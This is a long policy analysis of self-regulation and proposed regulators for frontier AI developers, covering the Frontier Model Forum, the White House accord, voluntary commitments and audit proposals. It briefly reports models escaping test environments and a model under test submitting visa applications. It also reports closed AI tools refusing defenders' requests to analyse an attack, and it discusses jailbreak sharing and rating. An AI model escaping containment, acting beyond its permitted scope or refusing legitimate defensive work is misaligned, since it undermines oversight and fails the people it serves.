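The 2026 proposals for an AI body modelled on FINRA have prompted two constitutional objections. One is that the government would have too little control over the body. The other is that the body would exercise government power through people the government had not properly appointed.

Thomas answers the first objection with supervision. The supervisor would approve every rule before it took effect, hear appeals and be able to punish developers itself. A developer could then go to federal court. Thomas accepts that the private body could not have exclusive power to enforce the rules. His arrangement would probably satisfy every court that has ruled on the horseracing authority's rule-making, and it would give the supervisor some of the enforcement powers that the Fifth Circuit found the FTC lacked.

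Thomas's proposal for an AI body might not fully satisfy the Fifth Circuit. Judge Duncan counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as one of the ways the SEC stays in charge, but Thomas would let only the AI body's own board remove its members, to protect them from political pressure.

Thomas leaves the heaviest sanctions mainly to the supervisor, but he would also require models to pass a set of safety tests before release. A failed test would keep a product off the market even if nobody called it a penalty. A court might not treat every failed test like an expulsion, because a large developer could survive a delay that would close a small one. A developer with only one important model would be in a position much closer to Alpine's.

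Supervision is a weaker answer to the second objection. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), by a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that Congress cannot copy FINRA because FINRA is itself unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President appoints important federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser ones. FINRA's officials enforce federal law, but none of them is appointed in either of these ways.

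Alpine had raised the same argument as an alternative to its nondelegation claim. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that Alpine said FINRA had too much power if it was private, and that its officials were improperly appointed if it was part of the government. The court did not decide the appointments question.

The Fifth Circuit rejected an Appointments Clause challenge to the horseracing authority. The court applied a test from a Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the passenger railway, which asks whether the government created the corporation by a special law, for government purposes, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing authority's founders had incorporated it under Delaware law shortly before Congress acted, and the government appoints none of its directors. The court therefore concluded that the authority was private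 and that the Appointments Clause did not apply.

The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the Fifth Circuit asked the wrong question, because anyone with a continuing position and significant federal power is an officer, whatever the legal form of the organisation. The institute filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to take up the issue. On that view, an AI body whose directors could issue binding rules would have the same defect as FINRA, however closely an agency supervised it. The argument has some force, because otherwise Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by setting up a company. Duncan replied that the nondelegation doctrine already prevents this, since the company could use its power only under an agency's control.

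Under current Fifth Circuit law, the safest design would give the agency firm control over the AI body's decisions and little say in choosing its directors. The FTC neither appoints the horseracing authority's board nor approves its budget, and Duncan did not think this made the authority's rule-making unconstitutional. If the Supreme Court adopts the Cato Institute's view, the AI body's directors will have to be proper federal appointees or give up their binding powers.

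Frazier's Cato Institute article suggests reducing both risks by dividing the work according to how coercive it is. Private organisations would write technical standards, test models and audit developers. A federal agency would decide whether to demand evidence, punish a developer or block a model, or would at least review such decisions before they took effect. The private organisations would then have much less government power that anyone could challenge.

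The government would also have to act quickly, because a model may be out of date by the end of a long appeal. Frazier would have Congress set deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Allowing release would protect developers from a mistaken ban, but if the test was right, it would expose the public to a dangerous model during the appeal.

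## The bodies that AI developers run today

AI developers already run several safety bodies, but none has enough power over a company to raise the constitutional questions that the horseracing authority faces. The most important is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. It publishes guidance and helps its members share information about risks. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that included a promise to work with outside auditors. Unlike the Forum, the accord has a government task force behind it, but both are voluntary.

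### Who controls the Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta later joined the four founders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company, and most of them work in policy roles there. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, a copy of which is on the data site Siviq. The companies that would have to obey any rule therefore fill every seat, whereas even IPSO's complaints committee has a majority of independent members.

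xAI, Elon Musk's company, had still not joined by April 2026. No Chinese developer has a seat on the board, and neither does Nvidia, whose chips much of the industry uses.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. It took in $2 million in the year to June 2024 and $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which would fit a flat fee of $500,000 from each of four members, then six. That $3 million would pay for little inspection of six of the largest AI developers. The Forum has at least as much money per member as FINRA, whose $1.3 billion budget works out at no more than about $430,000 for each firm it regulates, but a typical brokerage is tiny compared with Google.

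The Forum also began with almost no staff. It hired its executive director in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024. It spent $1 million in that first year, about a fifth of it on lawyers.

### What a member has to do

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or widely deploy frontier models, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models and that a review could delay or suspend a release. Finally, it must support outside research, take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

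These are real conditions, and the one about delaying a release is fairly demanding, but they apply when a company joins. The Forum has published no procedure for checking later whether a member still meets them, and no penalty for a member that doesn't. If a company joined with a good safety review and then told its staff to ignore the results, the Forum would have no announced way to discover this, rule on it, tell the public or expel the company. Thomas notes that Anthropic has since dropped a safety guarantee for new models and that OpenAI has cut its testing time. Neither change broke a published Forum rule.

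The Forum writes guidance that no member has to follow, so it carries out only part of the first of the five steps in enforcing a rule.

Expelling a member would be awkward even if the Forum had a procedure for it. The directors all come from member companies, so a company's competitors would be voting to remove it, which would create antitrust risk. The penalty would also be mild. An expelled company could still sell its models, as xAI does without being a member, and would mainly lose access to what the other members share with one another.

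### Sharing information about risks

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. The first is weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The second is threats from people trying to steal or tamper with a model. The third is signs that a model has acquired a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

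The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, among other things, and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer. It names no model that changed as a result. Some secrecy is sensible, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But outsiders are in much the same position as the people living near Peach Bottom, who could not know what INPO's inspectors had found.

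The agreement also helps companies find flaws in models rather than identify companies that have broken a rule. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body that something has gone wrong. A company could hide a serious accident from the public without breaking the agreement.

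Shared know-how can still change what companies do. In the ten-firm example, every firm complied without the threat of punishment once the others had taught it a cheaper method. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can fix its own model without discovering the problem first. Sharing this kind of knowledge is probably the Forum's best chance of making models safer.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers. That would be good for safety, but it would make membership less valuable and expulsion an even weaker penalty. By contrast, the chemical distributors' association could be strict with its members because they had something to lose by leaving.

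### Reports, ratings and research grants

The Forum has published a series of technical reports on how a developer should manage severe risks, covering tests for dangerous abilities, the level of risk at which it should act, safeguards and outside assessments. It has also worked on biology in some detail. A May 2025 brief described an emerging agreement among companies about when a model's biological abilities "may require" more testing or stronger safeguards, wording that leaves a developer free to do neither.

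In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Under the method, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that takes an expert months to find and slightly improves one kind of attack would rate low, while one that anybody could paste into a chat window to get many kinds of attack code would rate high.

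The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. If the ratings prove consistent, a regulator could base a clear rule on them, such as a one-week deadline for fixing any jailbreak in the top tier. For now, each developer decides what to do about a bad rating.

The Forum also supports safety research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that its founders and several philanthropists started in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum took over management of the fund after the institute that had been running it announced its own closure.

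One grant helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Developers can use it to check whether a model might help someone do dangerous laboratory work. A company might well hold back a model after a worrying score, but the Forum does not set a score at which companies must do so.

It is hard to trace any change in a developer's conduct to the Forum. The Forum claims a key role in pioneering its members' written safety frameworks. But Anthropic published one in September 2023, before the Forum issued its guidance on them, and all six members promised governments in 2024 to write them. The guidance may have made the frameworks better or more alike. To show that it has made models safer, the Forum would have to give examples, such as a release that a member delayed because of a shared warning.

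### The Partnership on AI and the Open Secure AI Alliance

The Partnership on AI is older than the Forum and has a broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its partners include charities, universities and news organisations, so people outside the industry have more of a voice. It writes voluntary guidance on subjects such as releasing new models and labelling AI-generated media. Some organisations that endorsed the media guidance have published case studies of how they applied it, but these are self-reported, and the Partnership does not fine anyone for falling short. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

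Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, during a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its members build and share free security tools. They also want governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The Alliance is therefore partly a campaign against restrictions on its members' products.

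The campaign has a reasonable argument. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, closed AI tools blocked requests to help analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

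Open weights make enforcement harder, because nobody can recall a model after people have copied it. A regulator could still fine the developer, but it would have to act before release to prevent harm.

The Alliance's founding statement sets no duties for members. By August it had more than 120 members, and a working group had drafted guidelines for confidentially collecting reports of AI security incidents and near misses. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes how analysts would look for safeguards that keep failing, then publish advice. If companies reported honestly, this could reveal problems that no single company would notice, but a company with something to hide could choose not to report it.

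### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). In the month before, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI then cancelled a release over safety concerns, and Trump and the Speaker of the House called the industry's leaders to a meeting.

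Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- **Controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
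- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm makes an independent assessment of the controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone else and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The company runs three of these layers itself and chooses who provides the fourth. It also sets the goals for its controls, and the auditor assesses whether the controls meet them. Suppose one developer designs a monitor to catch half of its models' attempts to break into other systems, and it catches half. Another aims for 99% and catches 97%. The more careful developer may fail its audit while the less careful one passes. Responsible Care's audits had a similar weakness because they checked management systems, not emissions.

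Common standards would fix this, and the signatories promised to meet regularly to write some. Until those standards exist, the accord's four layers work more like advice than rules a company could clearly break.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard, he also likened it to "almost like a constitution". The companies did not agree to police one another as nuclear operators do. Musk had suggested earlier in the month that competing developers test each other's models before release, which would have come close, but the four layers do not include this.

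### Who signed and who did not

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Forum and develop AI models. Nvidia and xAI signed but had no seat on the Forum's board in its latest annual report. The Alliance's membership is different again. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are absent.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | White House accord |
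|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of these eight companies takes part in exactly two of the three groups. A company that dislikes one group's demands can therefore point to its work in another, and no group could set a standard for all eight by agreement among its own members. Chinese developers did not sign the accord either.

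### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former SEC chairman. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Due by | What each company should do |
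|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord is easier to judge because it sets dates, such as 1 January for having an auditor in place. But the order is odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for those auditors to apply. Board committees are due to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so a first meeting might have little to review beyond the existence of the standards. The commitment to hold that meeting is also worded more softly. CNA's *US administration officials met with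 signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a White House statement saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold it.

Nobody has defined who qualifies as an auditor. Business Standard reports that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. One company could meet the deadline by hiring a specialist laboratory that spends months trying to make its models misbehave, and another by hiring a consultant to read its policies.

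OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that its planned tasks include setting qualifications for auditors and rules for reporting incidents. On that timetable, companies could hire auditors before anyone has set the qualifications. Meta, Nvidia and xAI would have to decide whether to accept rules written by three competitors.

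The audits have no deadline, as Stan points out. A company could hire an auditor in December, release several models in the spring and receive the auditor's findings in the summer. Google released four models in seven weeks, so the findings may describe a product that customers have stopped using. A better rule would require the auditor to finish before each major release, or at least once every few months.

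The public may not learn the results. Of the five commitments, the companies agreed to announce only the plan for technical controls. Auditors report to the board committee, and the companies have not agreed to publish those reports or even the auditors' names. By contrast, FINRA and IPSO publish their findings against firms.

The accord also sets no penalty. If an auditor finds that a control has failed, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. If the committee does nothing, the auditor has no agreed way to take the matter further. INPO could at least write to a utility's board, its insurer and the government when managers ignored its inspectors.

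The task force can put some pressure on companies outside the accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the task force took its first action in October after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. But the accord creates no new legal duties for the task force to enforce.

### Whether a common start is worth much

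Developers argue that a company that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and that no company can solve this problem alone. If they all spend the extra month, none of them falls behind. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic think industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent such a "race to the bottom". Industry practices can also change faster than laws.

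The history of the power grid gives some support for starting with voluntary standards. NERC had long experience of writing standards before Congress made them compulsory, so its federal supervisor could approve most of them fairly quickly. The accord's signatories accept that governments may eventually turn their measures into law. If Congress does act, auditors who know how to examine a developer and companies that are used to giving them access will help.

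Critics reply that a common start does little to stop a company from dropping out later. Thomas's complaint about voluntary frameworks, that nothing prevents a competitor from undercutting the companies that take safety seriously, applies to the accord too. A developer that falls behind in 2027 would gain most by skipping its audit while the others were completing theirs. The grid's history is also partly discouraging, since its standards became compulsory only after a huge blackout.

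The critics are right that nothing in the accord compels a company to keep its promises. American law does forbid companies to deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned might face a case from the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force. But that law would not stop a developer from openly leaving the accord.

The threat of a law could do more. By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. If developers think one might pass, they have a reason to make the accord work, but also a reason to do only enough to make a law look unnecessary. A legislator in a hurry may see little difference between six signed contracts with auditors and six thorough audits.

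## Whether AI developers keep commitments that nobody enforces

The White House accord is too new to judge. However, AI developers made similar promises to governments in 2023 and 2024, and nobody could fine or expel a company for ignoring them. The companies' conduct since then is the closest available evidence of what an AI body without sanctions would achieve.

### The 2023 White House commitments

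In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

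Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

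The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 got no points for this, and none got all three points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure is impossible, because the average would be only 21% even if the other five companies had two points each. Companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with half scoring zero.

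The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Half the companies made no models that generate either and got the points automatically, but the other half still averaged 84%. All 16 companies also published what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more without making theft easier.

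A point isn't always strong evidence that a company kept its commitment, either. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Some promises were also too vague to break. For example, the signatories committed to "advancing privacy", and almost any privacy project would count.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that the Forum improves its members, because membership helped them earn a point for sharing information about risks, and the commitments suited large developers better than companies that mostly use other firms' models.

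### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and limiting severe risks. Each company had to state which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest promise, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the company's limits.

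This record is easier to check because the companies promised to publish their limits by a set date, the next major summit, in France in early 2025, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Of the other eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its own devices.

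More than half of the 12 frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the deadline may have led some companies to publish sooner. But writing a policy is one of the easiest safety promises for a company to keep. Months after the deadline, 40% of the signatories had still not kept it in full, and nobody was responsible for pursuing them.

Companies that did publish frameworks left themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54%.

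The standard is demanding for a young industry, so the low scores are not very surprising. The wording of the frameworks is a bigger concern. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 did not provide for internal audits of how they manage AI risks. An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a framework.

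### Independent ratings

The latest broad ratings come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies.

| Company | White House score, 2024 | Seoul framework, June 2026 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
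|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Did not sign | Not published | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F |

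The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they examined. Such a trial measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using its model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

The grades are partly a matter of opinion, since each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute also counted whether companies had answered its survey and whether they had endorsed its own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company could run careful tests and still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute.

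The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades. Anthropic came first or second in all three assessments, even though the researchers used different methods. But all three relied heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes well about safety could have ranked higher in each than its conduct justified.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Publishing a framework does not stop a company from changing it. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous limits. According to the reviewers, OpenAI can now adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled its earlier pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to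 suggest that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because it publishes a log of them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. Under the policy, if a model gained a certain ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards or stop.

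The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists several earlier retreats from its commitments. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next level of danger by the time it developed models at the current level. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but the company began applying the standard that same month, so outsiders can't tell whether it had changed its mind about the risk or needed a standard it could meet.

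The biggest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The new version removed that guarantee and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group.

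Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

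Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, Washington had become less interested in safety rules, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help. The company kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it had been able to introduce at a reasonable cost.

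Critics saw the change as a breach of trust, and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were more sympathetic. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

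The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund note that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of this exception covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic broadened it in the second. Some people complained that the company had let them think the promise was firmer than it was.

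### One careless rival

Anthropic still promises to delay its most advanced models in some circumstances, depending on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match those measures.

Suppose instead that Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one careless. It has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to it. A single careless rival can therefore release Anthropic from its obligation to wait when waiting would hurt Anthropic most.

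This is the free-rider problem from the ten-firm example, written into a company's policy. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, but only if leading companies in several countries, including China, did the same under terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute noted that no company had committed to moving first. A body that could hold every developer to the same delay would remove their main excuse for not slowing down.

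### Revised and broken promises

Anthropic openly revised its pause promise and said it had not yet had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. By contrast, the six companies that signed at Seoul and published nothing broke their promise, because the deadline to publish passed while the promise was still in force.

However, a company that can rewrite its own rules can change a rule instead of breaking it. A power company that finds a NERC standard too expensive has to obey it until NERC and its federal supervisor change it. Anthropic could change its rules with only its own board's approval, after consulting an outside trust that helps oversee the company.

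Anthropic also made the Seoul promise, which it can't revise alone. If it judged a model's risks intolerable but released the model because rivals were doing the same, it would break that promise. But each company sets its own limits, so Anthropic could avoid a breach by deciding that the risks were tolerable after all.

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks could weaken the frameworks. California now allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that wants to avoid fines has a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, which may let it set more ambitious goals elsewhere.

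The new policy does give outsiders more information. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some that only its staff use. It must also admit when it thinks the risks are high, even if it goes ahead. Williams and Freund consider this a real improvement, but they note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

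### What an auditor could see

Outsiders usually cannot check the exact conditions of a company's safety test or find out whether the company withheld a bad result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to confidential records, models and staff, much as companies open their accounts to financial auditors. The auditors would publish their conclusions without revealing the confidential information behind them.

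Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI developers. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly judge one system at a time. The second requires more confidential access and looks at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

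Suppose a developer claims that only 20 employees can copy its model weights. An auditor at the first level might have to accept the company's list of names. At the second level, the auditor might compare the list with access records and interview staff. At the fourth, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had faked the records. Any of these audits would give the public more information about weight security than the White House scores do.

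An audit can go out of date within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. They also want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and to create a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the same safeguards would apply to those organisations.

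Existing promises fall well short of this. The White House accord calls for an outside auditor but doesn't set a level of assurance. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review which, like Responsible Care's audits, checks procedures and not results. The company must have its risk reports reviewed externally only if its oversight trust asks for a review, or if a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

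Better audits would not have prevented the failures described here, because the missed Seoul deadline was public and Anthropic announced its own change. Auditors can find hidden breaches, but somebody else has to stop a company from openly abandoning a rule.

### Missing comparisons and missing data

Nobody knows what these companies would have done if they had made no promises. They might have tested their models anyway to protect their reputations or because they expected regulation. The European Union and California now require safety frameworks from leading developers, so companies may have published fuller frameworks in 2026 more because of those laws than because of their Seoul commitments.

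In the 2026 ratings, Z.ai and Mistral, which signed at Seoul but published no framework, averaged 0.6 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed, averaged 0.7. The companies that signed without following through do not seem to have had better safety practices than those that never signed, though four companies are far too few to be sure.

Some evidence suggests that a voluntary promise can change what a company does. Anthropic says that its original policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own account, but it fits the rest of the record, in which Anthropic kept the less burdensome safeguards and withdrew the guarantee that might have forced it to stop. An AI body without sanctions could probably get companies to adopt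 measures that burden them little, but it would have trouble holding them to a delay that lost them customers.

The record shows much more about what companies disclose than about how safe they are. A developer with excellent security but no public documents would score zero on the White House indicators for weight security, and one that published a good policy and ignored it could score full marks. OpenAI earned a point for sharing information with the government because it had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test its models. But in 2026 the company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

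AI has nothing like the emissions reports that let researchers test Responsible Care. The closest equivalent may be incident reports required by state law. California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York requires a report within 72 hours. If the states publish enough of these reports, researchers could begin to check whether companies that make more safety promises have fewer accidents, though they would have to allow for accidents that companies fail to notice or report.

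## Proposals to give an AI body binding powers

By the summer of 2026, the largest AI developers were asking the federal government for rules that would bind all of them. The government had already begun to restrict their models without publishing any rules. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to disable them for nearly three weeks. OpenAI made significant changes to its next model at the government's request. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies thought officials had overreacted to the safety problems they found.

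Under most of that summer's proposals, someone outside the company would examine a frontier model before its release. The proposals differ on who should do this and whether a bad result could keep the model off the market.

### Google, Hassabis and Bessent

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests a federally supervised "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Industry would fund it, and its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, in proportions that Google leaves open. The supervisor could be the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department.

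At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Auditors would examine the models themselves only after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

Until then, a developer that promised little could pass its audit easily, as under the White House accord. Developers could respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. Google names no penalty for a failed audit. Its paper refers to enforcing safety measures, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary.

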